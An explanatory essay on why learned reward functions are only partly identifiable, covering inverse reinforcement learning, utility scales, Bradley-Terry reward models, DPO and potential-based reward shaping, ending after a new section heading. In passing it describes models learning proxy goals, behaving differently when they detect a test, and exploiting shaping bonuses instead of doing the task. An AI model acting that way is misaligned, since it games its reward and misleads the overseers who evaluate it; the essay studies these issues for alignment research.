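# Non-identifiability of learned values and what it means to say what a model wants

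## What does it mean for a goal to be underdetermined?

A goal is underdetermined when the evidence about an agent fits more than one goal. The problem arises whenever someone infers goals from choices, as economists do when they infer preferences from purchases, and biologists when they infer an animal's aims from its movements. It has become a technical subject in machine learning because engineers build systems by inferring a goal from human behaviour or judgements, and then have to ask what goal the finished system has. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the fact that people can do the same thing for different reasons. This is often harmless, since all the candidate goals give the same answer to the question at hand. It becomes a problem when goals that fit all the behaviour seen so far imply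 different choices in a case that has not come up yet.

### Rewards, returns and policies

Suppose a courier makes one delivery per shift. From the depot, the left road leads straight to a near customer, and the right road leads along an empty stretch to a far customer. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and reward, describes this with states (the depot, the empty road, each customer's door), actions (left or right) and a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. Here the near delivery has a reward of 3, the far one 5, and the empty road 0.

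The return of a course of action is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the left-hand road returns 3 and the right-hand road returns 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A policy is a rule that says how likely the agent is to take each action in each state, and an optimal policy takes only actions that lead to the highest available return. Here that means always turning right. (At γ = 0.5 the far delivery would return only 2.5, and the optimal policy would be to turn left.)

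Real couriers make mistakes. Researchers usually allow for this by assuming Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with the return it leads to:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

Here Q(a) is the return available after taking action a and choosing well from then on, and β sets how reliable the chooser is. At β = 1 the courier turns right on about 82% of shifts, and at β = 5 on more than 99.9%. Her errors are random and become more frequent as the two roads come closer in value. The model cannot represent a courier who systematically misjudges one of the roads. Skalse and Abate describe the model as a form of noisy optimality, and they consider the true relation between human preferences and behaviour far too complex for any such formula.

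### Two senses of "learned values"

Engineers might watch the courier, fit a reward function to her driving, and use it to train a delivery robot. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The engineers might also ask her which of two routes is better and fit a reward function to her answers. Either way, the "learned values" are an estimate of what a person wants.

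The phrase can also mean the goal that the robot itself has by the end of its training, which may be different. *Institutional AI* (2026) names two mechanisms. In mesa-optimisation, training produces an internal procedure that ranks actions by its own criteria, which happened to work during training. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns an objective that fits the training cases but does not carry over as intended when circumstances change. In an example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), engineers train a model to predict whether a piece of code is correct, and every label they give it is right. The model may learn to predict correctness, or it may equally learn to predict the label that the engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they diverge on adversarial code.

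The same mathematics covers both senses because both involve a hidden reward function, a process that turns it into something visible, and an observer that tries to infer the reward from what is visible. In the first sense, the reward belongs to a person and the observer is a learning algorithm. In the second, it belongs to a trained model and the observer is a researcher. Training, like the observer, has only behaviour to work with, so it cannot favour one of two goals that lead to identical behaviour on every training case. Something else about the model or the procedure must determine which goal the model ends up with.

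Few would deny that a person has motives, however complicated, but a reward function that fits a model's choices may correspond to nothing inside the model. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a utility function can summarise a pattern in a language model's choices without identifying the internal representation that produces them. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that results on what IRL can identify typically assume an agent whose policy does not depend on how the observer collects the data.

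The purpose of the inferred reward also matters, and Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation from understanding. Engineers who only want a robot to drive like the courier can use any reward that produces her driving, but someone who wants to know her motives needs the true reward or something close to it.

### Too little data, and the wrong kind

Suppose the engineers know γ and β, know that the empty road has a reward of 0, and want to find the two delivery rewards, *n* for the near customer and *f* for the far one. If they watch ten shifts and see eight right turns, a 95% confidence interval for how much more the right-hand road returns than the left, 0.9*f* − *n*, runs from slightly below 0 to above 3. After a million shifts, they know the frequency of right turns almost exactly, so they know that 0.9*f* − *n* is 1.5 to within about a hundredth.

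Observing more shifts makes the estimate of 1.5 more precise but does not determine *n* and *f* separately. The data fit *n* = 3, *f* = 5, but they also fit *n* = −4, *f* ≈ −2.8, which would describe a courier who finds both deliveries unpleasant. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would fix it uniquely, and partially identifiable if such data would only narrow it to a set. In this example, the difference in return is identifiable and the two rewards are only partially identifiable. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this is a property of the model, not of any particular estimator, because if two reward functions produce the same distribution of data, no method that uses only those data can distinguish them.

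*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats each piece of feedback as a cut that removes part of the space of possible rewards, and measures ambiguity by the volume that remains. With little data, there have been few cuts, so the remaining region is large. But for a courier who never errs, every shift makes the same cut, 0.9*f* ≥ *n*, so half the plane remains however long the engineers watch. That half includes *n* = *f* = 0, the reward of someone who does not care where she drives.

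A courier who makes mistakes therefore reveals more than one who doesn't, because the error rate shows how much better one road is, not just which one is better. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for people who compare whole courses of action, and warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If the errors are not Boltzmann errors, the extra information may be spurious.

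*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers a harder case, in which the people comparing answers vary in how much attention they pay and have default answers they fall back on. Any reward then fits the comparisons, given suitable defaults. Collecting more samples of the same kind, using a larger reward model, or adding a Bayesian prior is not enough by itself to recover the right one. A prior will single out a candidate, but only on the basis of assumptions the engineers made before they saw any data.

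*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes perhaps the most deflating candidate goal. For a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational agent, the logarithm of each action's probability is itself a reward function that reproduces the behaviour, so the data always fit the hypothesis that the agent's goal is to act the way it acts.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a result by Amin and Singh that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, given strong assumptions. The observer must see everything and be able to design environments at will, and the agent must be a perfect maximiser that generalises perfectly to new environments.

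### What a utility scale leaves free

A reward function assigns numbers to steps, while a utility function assigns them to whole outcomes so that the agent prefers gambles with higher expected, or average, utility. A route's return combines the rewards from its steps. If the courier chooses among gambles over routes by their expected return, then return is her utility function for routes.

Even this much richer evidence leaves the zero point and unit of the utility scale open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff, and who finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If they are assigned 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must be 4. The second scale is four times the first,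 plus one, and both describe the same traveller. Cardiff is worth a third more than Bangkok on the first scale but only a quarter more on the second, so neither figure describes the traveller's tastes. However, the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is one third of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok on both scales.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result in the 1940s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, the theorem covers an agent whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions:

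- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: for any three ranked outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: mixing the same third prize, at the same odds, into two lotteries does not reverse the preference between them.

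Such an agent chooses as if to maximise expected utility. If a utility function *u* fits its choices, the only others that fit have the form *au* + *b*, where *a* is any positive number and *b* is any constant.

Temperature behaves the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that a thing at 60 °C is not twice as hot as a thing at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the readings are 140 and 86, so the ratio is no longer two. Ratios of differences, however, stay the same, as Suppes and Zinnes (1963) explain in *Basic Measurement Theory*. If three days reach 60, 79 and 99 °F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second, and converting everything to Celsius gives 0.95 again. They propose a rule: a numerical statement is meaningful only if its truth stays the same under every admissible change of scale. They add that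 if the choice of Fahrenheit were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could distinguish it from Celsius, and that the idea of such an experiment is absurd. The Kelvin scale does have a zero that is not arbitrary, and on it "twice as hot" makes sense. So whether a statement is meaningful depends on what fixes the scale, and a further physical fact can give meaning to a statement that had none before.

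Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions supply neither such a zero for utility nor a common unit between people. Two travellers with identical preferences over every lottery may differ completely in how much they care, and their utilities would not reflect the difference. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* accepts subtracting one utility from another as legitimate, since that cancels the added constant. Normalising utilities to add them up across people requires a further choice, which the theorem does not settle.

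### The test

Skalse and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general framework for rewards. Let *F* be the process that turns a reward function *R* into data, such as the courier's driving. Two reward functions are equivalent if *F* gives the same data for both, and this sorts all possible reward functions into equivalence classes. Unlimited data can lead the engineers to the right class but never to one member of it. Now let *g* be whatever they want to work out from the reward, whether a policy for the robot or a verdict on the courier's motives. The use *g* tolerates the ambiguity of *F* if

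$$F(R_1) = F(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions, which is to say that the answer is the same throughout each class. Ambiguity is also inherited. If an intermediate result is too ambiguous for some purpose, then so is everything the engineers could calculate from it.

To assess a claim about a particular agent's goal, we need only consider the class of goals consistent with that agent's data. The data establish the claim if it is true of every goal in the class. If it is true of some and false of others, anyone who asserts it is relying on something besides the data.

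Finding the right class depends on having the right *F*. The engineers assumed that they knew how the courier's reward produces her choices, and that she knows where the roads lead. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world, so the class grows without the second assumption.

Suppose those assumptions hold, and the courier never errs and always turns right. Her class then contains every pair with 0.9*f* greater than *n*. Three of its members:

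| Near reward | Far reward | Return, left | Return, right | Her choice | Her choice if she may also stay in, for a return of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | right | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | right | right |
| −4 | −4 | −4 | −3.6 | right | stay in |

The claim "Turning right is the best policy at this depot" passes the test because it is true for every member of the class. Engineers who want a robot to drive this route can therefore train it on any of the three rewards without knowing which one is the courier's.

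The claim "She likes the far delivery better than the near one" fails because it is true in the first two rows but not in the third, where she dislikes both equally and takes the long road to put off the unpleasant part by a step. We can still say that *if* the near delivery has a positive reward, the far one has a larger reward, since 0.9*f* can exceed a positive *n* only when *f* is larger than *n*. All of these claims would get the same verdicts for a trained robot that always turned right. The difference between the rewards would show in the last column, because an agent with the third reward stops making deliveries as soon as it has the option of staying in.

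## What do pairwise comparisons reveal about a reward, and what do they leave free?

People often find it easier to say which of two pieces of writing they prefer than to score either one. Developers of language models therefore fit a reward function to people's choices between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers give a language model a prompt *x*, sample two answers, and ask a person to pick one. After collecting many choices, they train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer *y* a number *r*(*x*, *y*), so that the answers people picked tend to get higher numbers. They then tune the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

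To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

This is Boltzmann-rational choice with two options and β set to 1. If the two rewards are equal, people pick each answer half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, people pick the better answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences.

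### The free constant

Now add to every reward a constant *c*(*x*) that may differ from prompt to prompt but is the same for all answers to one prompt. Each exponential in the formula gains the factor $e^{c(x)}$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)+c(x)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)+c(x)} + e^{r(x,y_2)+c(x)}} = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Adding *c*(*x*) changes no choice probability, so no number of choices can reveal it. Asking people to rank ten answers instead of two doesn't help. The usual model treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining answer, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the same factor cancels at every step. The differences in reward between answers to one prompt are identifiable, though, since each is the logarithm of the odds that people choose one answer over the other.

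Suppose two prompts, a request for a birthday poem and a question about a tax form, have two answers each. The poems have rewards 2 and 1, and the tax answers have rewards 0 and −1. People pick the better answer 73% of the time for both prompts. If we add 5 to the rewards of both tax answers, making them 5 and 4, the figure is still 73%. But both tax answers now have higher rewards than either poem, when before they had lower ones.

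It might seem that a language model tuned on these two reward functions would turn out differently, but it doesn't. Developers usually tune for high reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. If π is the tuned model's policy and π_ref the original model's, they look for the π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

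The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and λ sets how much drift costs. Adding *c*(*x*) raises the average reward at prompt *x* by exactly *c*(*x*) whatever the policy, because every answer the model could give there receives it. All policies gain equally, and the best one stays the best. (This relies on the prompts coming from outside. A model that could influence which prompts it receives would have a reason to seek out those with a high constant.)

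The explicit solution will be useful below. For a single prompt, we can rewrite the objective as

$$-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \lambda \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The second term does not depend on π, and the first is largest when π = π\*, so π\* is the tuned policy. Adding *c*(*x*) multiplies both the numerator and *Z*(*x*) by $e^{c(x)/\lambda}$, which cancels again. If the original model gives the two answers to each prompt equally often and λ is 0.5, the tuned model gives the better answer 88% of the time at both prompts, before and after the shift.

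### How direct preference optimization uses the freedom

*Z*(*x*) is a sum over every text the model could write, so nobody can compute it exactly. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid it. Solving the policy formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

The intractable term is one of the constants that don't affect Bradley-Terry probabilities. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. This leaves a formula for people's choices in terms of the language model's own probabilities. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers train the language model to make the observed choices as probable as possible under this formula, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's output beat human-written summaries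 in about 61% of GPT-4's comparisons, compared with 57% for the standard method at its best, so leaving *c*(*x*) unresolved did not hurt performance on this task.

A model trained this way still has an implicit reward, λ log(π/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues prove that every equivalence class contains a reward function of this form, the one for which *Z*(*x*) is 1 at every prompt. In the example it scores the poems and the tax answers identically:

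| Reward function | Poems | Tax answers | People pick the better answer | Tuned model gives the better answer | Top score overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 0, −1 | 73% | 88% | a poem |
| 5 added to tax answers | 2, 1 | 5, 4 | 73% | 88% | a tax answer |
| Implicit in DPO | 0.28, −0.72 | 0.28, −0.72 | 73% | 88% | tie |

Like the other two rankings, the tie is not a fact about people. The implicit reward measures how much more often the tuned model gives an answer than the original model did. If the original model had written the better poem only 10% of the time, that poem's implicit reward would be 0.75 instead of 0.28, even with no change in anyone's preferences. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, conclude that rewards learned from choices between answers to the same prompt shouldn't be used to compare answers to different prompts.

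Wu and colleagues also show that the constant can affect training without changing the optimum. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns an estimate of how much reward to expect at each prompt and reinforces answers that score above it. If engineers add 5 to the tax rewards and start from the same estimate as before, every tax answer scores above the estimate at first, including the bad ones, so PPO updates the model differently on the same batch of data. Adding the 5 doesn't change the updates made by DPO or by Wu and colleagues' own algorithm, which samples answers in pairs and uses only the difference in their rewards. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 chose their algorithm's answers over PPO's 57% of the time, but the two algorithms differ in other respects, so the constant may explain only part of that result.

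### The unit of reward

The Bradley-Terry formula as written leaves out the chooser's reliability, β. With β included, the probability of choosing the first answer is σ(β(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), which stays the same if we double every reward and halve β. Developers fix β at 1 by convention, so a reward gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-reward answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. Careless annotators will therefore produce a reward model with smaller gaps than careful ones, even if both groups care equally about the difference between the answers.

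Unlike *c*(*x*), the scale of the reward affects the tuned policy. The policy depends on *r*/λ, so doubling the rewards in the example raises the better answer's share from 88% to 98% unless the engineers also double λ. Engineers who try several values of λ and keep the one that works best are in effect choosing the scale of the reward too.

### Answers that nobody compared

The constant *c*(*x*) is free because annotators never compare answers to different prompts. Something similar happens within a prompt if the comparisons fall into separate groups. Suppose annotators compare A with B, and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. We can then add any constant to the rewards of both C and D and fit the data equally well. Unlike *c*(*x*), this constant changes the tuned policy, because the four answers share one probability distribution. A large enough constant will make the tuned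 model almost never write A, however much people like it.

In a typical RLHF dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so the data on their own consist of isolated pairs. *N* answers come with *N*/2 comparisons, whereas estimating *N* separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of *N* log *N*. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts such datasets with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the outputs of competing language models. The Arena data it cites cover 130 models, with an average of more than 26,000 matches per model.

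The network connects them. It computes a reward from a numerical representation of the prompt and answer, so what it learns from comparing A with B also affects its score for a similar answer C. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward varies smoothly with the representation, a suitable network with enough data will recover the differences in reward for the kinds of pairs it trains on. Smoothness can therefore link C and D to A and B, but it cannot determine *c*(*x*), because a smooth reward plus a smooth function of the prompt is still smooth. A reward model trained only on same-prompt choices still scores both poems and tax answers, but the relative level of those scores is a by-product of the network and its training. This matters for any benchmark or data filter that pools scores across prompts.

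### From order to amount

We rely on the Bradley-Terry curve when we infer a gap of 1 from 73% agreement. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in some environments, error-free comparisons determine the reward only up to an order-preserving transformation that keeps zero at zero. As with the courier, errors reveal more about the reward only if they follow the assumed pattern. Researchers who fit utilities to language models' own choices rely on a similar assumption.

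In a model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, the appeal of each option varies from occasion to occasion according to a normal distribution, so choice probabilities follow the normal curve instead of the logistic one. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and C to D 99% of the time, the reward gap between C and D is 4.6 times the gap between A and B on the logistic curve, and 3.8 times on the normal curve. If they preferred C to D 99.9% of the time, the multiples would be 6.9 and 5.0. The two curves give roughly similar results for near-ties but diverge on lopsided choices, which produce most of the large rewards.

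In principle the data can test the curve, because for any three answers A, B and C, the reward gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 89%. Detecting that difference would take several thousand judgements of the same pair, but RLHF datasets usually contain only one judgement per pair.

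Sun and colleagues suggest assuming only that annotators are right more often when the gap in reward is larger. Under that assumption, the data support only an ordering of answers. They argue that an ordering is enough for optimisation. That is true for best-of-*N* sampling, in which the model writes *N* answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score, but not for tuning with a drift penalty. Suppose the original model gives three answers equally often and λ is 0.5. If their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the tuned model gives the top answer 87% of the time. If the rewards are 2, 1.9 and 0, the order is the same, but the tuned model gives the top answer only 54% of the time.

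### Disagreement, and two anchor questions

The 73% could describe one person who wavers, or a group of people who never waver but disagree with each other. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from annotators who each choose deterministically but have different biases, so the only randomness is in who gets the question. A small gap in reward may then mean either that everyone finds the answers about equally good or that people feel strongly and split almost evenly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a Bradley-Terry reward can reflect disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

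One response is to have the reward model output two numbers for each answer, a mean *r* and a standard deviation *s*, with *s* larger where opinions vary more. The probability that someone prefers the first answer is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Fang and colleagues prove that this extra flexibility brings an extra ambiguity: multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every probability as it was. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 imply that 76% of people prefer the first answer, and so do means of 4 and 2 with standard deviations of 2. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this only by fixing the amount of noise in advance. The problem is worse if annotators only ever compare answers to the same prompt, since each prompt can then have its own multiplier as well as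 its own constant. A larger fitted standard deviation at one prompt than at another would be no evidence that people disagree more about it.

Fang and colleagues remove both freedoms by adding two questions about each answer on its own. Is it above a low bar τ₁? Is it above a high bar τ₂? The proportion of people who say yes to each question gives a point on the normal curve, *z*₁ or *z*₂, which must equal (*r* − τ)/*s* for that bar. Two equations determine the two unknowns:

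$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the low bar is at 0 and the high bar is at 1. If 84% of people place an answer above the low bar and 50% place it above the high bar, then *z*₁ is 1 and *z*₂ is 0, so the answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% place it above the low bar and 50% still place it above the high bar, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The bars work like the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale. The values 0 and 1 are a convention, but the same convention now covers every answer to every prompt. The normal curve is still an assumption, and testing it would take at least a third bar.

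In simulations, the method recovered both the mean and the variance, while models trained on preferences alone did not. It also beat the alternatives on four real datasets in which annotators disagree. But those datasets mostly lack the questions the theorem requires, so Fang and colleagues generated the anchor labels themselves. They scored answers with an existing reward model or with language models as judges, then placed the bars at chosen percentiles of the scores. If the existing reward model learned from same-prompt choices, this doesn't seem to solve the problem, because the model's level at each prompt is arbitrary and that arbitrariness carries over to the labels. The theorem also assumes that the bars stay fixed from prompt to prompt, and labels from a model can't show whether people apply the same standard of "good" to a poem and to tax advice.

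Other kinds of absolute labels serve a similar purpose. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses "good", "normal" and "bad", on the grounds that a Bradley-Terry score gives developers no threshold for accepting an answer. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) analyse training on numerical ratings. The squared error splits into a part that depends on differences between answers to the same prompt and a part that penalises any gap between a prompt's mean reward and its mean rating. The second part determines *c*(*x*), to the extent that raters use the scale consistently.

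Comparisons can also supply an anchor if one option has a known value. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length leave no constant free, because one stretch can be empty and so have a return of 0. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to let people choose "no answer". That would put all prompts on one scale only if silence were equally bad for every prompt, and it is surely worse for someone asking how to treat a burn than for someone who wants a poem.

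### Comparing answers to different prompts

The most direct way to determine *c*(*x*) is to ask people to compare a poem with a tax answer. If the Bradley-Terry model holds for such choices, the original rewards in the example predict that people will prefer the better poem to the better tax answer 88% of the time, the shifted rewards predict 5%, and DPO's implicit reward predicts 50%. With enough comparisons linking the prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset would remain free.

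Sun and colleagues also recommend cross-prompt comparisons, but for a different reason. When one model writes two answers to the same prompt, the answers tend to be about equally good, so annotators often mislabel them. In a worked case with normally distributed quality, annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly, and about 84% if the spread of quality is roughly three times as wide. Drawing the two answers from different prompts increases the average gap in quality, and Sun and colleagues prove that this makes the labels more accurate under fairly general conditions. They also ran experiments with six language models and two datasets of requests, using 40,000 comparisons per reward model. Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons were better at picking answers in best-of-*N* sampling. The advantage was greatest when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality, and smaller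 when the researchers deliberately paired very good answers with very bad ones.

These experiments are good evidence that cross-prompt comparisons can make learning more efficient, but they provide little evidence about *c*(*x*). Best-of-*N* sampling chooses among answers to one prompt, where *c*(*x*) makes no difference, so the improvement must have come from better estimates of the differences within prompts. The annotators were also simulated by a "golden" reward model, which scored every answer to every prompt on one scale, so each cross-prompt comparison had a correct answer by construction.

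Human annotators comparing answers to different prompts would need to know what "better" means. Suppose they compare a fine poem with a passable explanation of a tax form. If the better answer is the one closer to the best possible answer to its own prompt, the poem probably wins. If it is the one that did more good for the person who asked, the tax explanation may win. Each criterion yields its own *c*(*x*), and choices between answers to the same prompt are compatible with all of them. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens a single Bradley-Terry scale for queries from different domains to a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. A chess rating predicts who will win at chess, but a chess player and a poker player have no shared game whose result a joint rating could predict. Someone could rank them by their percentile among players of their own game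 or by their prize money, and the two rankings could easily disagree.

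## Which different rewards lead to the same behaviour?

If the reward is zero at every step, every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the one an observer sees. Ng and Russell (2000) treated this degeneracy as a key difficulty in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and worked out which rewards make an observed policy optimal before proposing any method. Skalse and Abate credit them with the first formal statement of the IRL problem.

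Their condition applies to an agent that never errs and whose reward depends only on the state it is in. Let π be the observed policy and V(s) the return from state s onwards under π. Being in s pays the same whatever the agent does next, so π is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to a better next state:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

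Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition from Bellman optimality, the requirement that no change of action in any state would raise the return. V is a linear function of the rewards, so each line of the condition is a linear inequality. If two reward functions satisfy all the inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them. For the courier who always turns right, the condition reduces to 0.9*f* ≥ *n*, the half-plane described earlier.

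Ng and Russell choose the reward from this set that maximizes the observed policy's margin over the alternatives, minus a penalty for large rewards. Suppose the engineers require both of the courier's rewards to lie between −5 and 5, and make the penalty small. The margin 0.9*f* − *n* is widest at *f* = 5 and *n* = −5, so the method selects those values, which imply that she loves the far customer and hates the near one. Her driving is equally consistent with her liking both.

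### Potential shaping

A year earlier, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) had identified a large family of reward changes that never affect which policies are optimal. The paper addressed a practical problem with reward shaping, the common practice of adding bonuses for partial progress to help a system learn faster. Sometimes the system learns to collect the bonuses instead of doing the task.

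The safe bonuses come from a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each state. It can be any function that is zero wherever an episode ends. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is harmless, add up the discounted extras along a path through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_{n-1})\big] = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

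The potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the path ends at sₙ, Φ(sₙ) is zero. If the path goes on forever, γⁿ shrinks the last term to zero. Every path from s₀ therefore loses exactly Φ(s₀), and the paths keep their order. When outcomes depend on chance, every policy's average return also falls by Φ(s₀).

An agent moves from A to B to a goal G, with a discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching G. Its return from A is 0.9. If B has a potential of 10 and the other states have a potential of 0, the reward for moving from A to B becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the reward for moving from B to G becomes 1 + 0 − 10 = −9. The return from A is still 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9.

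If we read the new reward as a description of what the agent wants, the agent loves B and dislikes G. It still goes on to G, because staying at B for one step now gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and staying forever returns −10, which is worse than the −9 for going on to G. Leaving B and coming back doesn't help either, since returning to A gives −10 and the round trip from A nets 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If engineers gave a reward of 9 for each arrival at B without the matching penalty for leaving, an agent that shuttled between A and B forever would get about 47, compared with 9.9 for going to G. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

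The potential changes which things are wanted for their own sake and which are wanted for what they lead to. Under the original reward, B matters only as the way to G, but the shaped reward is positive for reaching B and negative for reaching G. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call separating immediate rewards from future ones the fundamental challenge of IRL.

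In one extreme case, the potential of each state is the best return available from it, which in the example is 0.9 at A and 1 at B. Both steps towards G then have a reward of 0, while waiting at B has a reward of −0.1 and going back to A has a reward of −0.19. The result is the optimal advantage function, which measures how much the agent loses by taking each action instead of the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that using this function as the reward gives the same optimal policies as the original reward. It gives the agent no goal except avoiding mistakes. The agent also doesn't need to look ahead, because the best actions have a reward of 0 and all others have an immediate negative reward.

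Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives the shaped reward with one that receives the original reward but starts with estimates of each action's return that already include the potential. Both make the same updates throughout, and for a broad category of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. An apparent preference for B could therefore be a high initial estimate of B's value.

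The free constant *c*(*x*) in a reward model is the one-step case of potential-based shaping. The state is the prompt, and the episode ends once the model has answered. The potential after the answer is zero, so shaping adds −Φ(*x*) to the reward of every answer to prompt *x*. In longer episodes, each state has its own free constant, but the added rewards must have the same discounted total along every path from a given state to the end of the episode.

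Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: any other addition to the reward may change the optimal policy unless we assume more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace earlier versions of the shaping result to work by Porteus in 1975 and describe the converse as partial, since it places a condition on the environment's transitions. In a given environment, many other changes leave the optimal policy the same. For example, raising the courier's far reward from 5 to 50 isn't shaping, because it widens the gap between the two roads, but a courier who never errs would still turn right.

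### What each kind of data fixes

Skalse and colleagues work out what each common source of data leaves undetermined about the reward, assuming a known environment and unlimited data.

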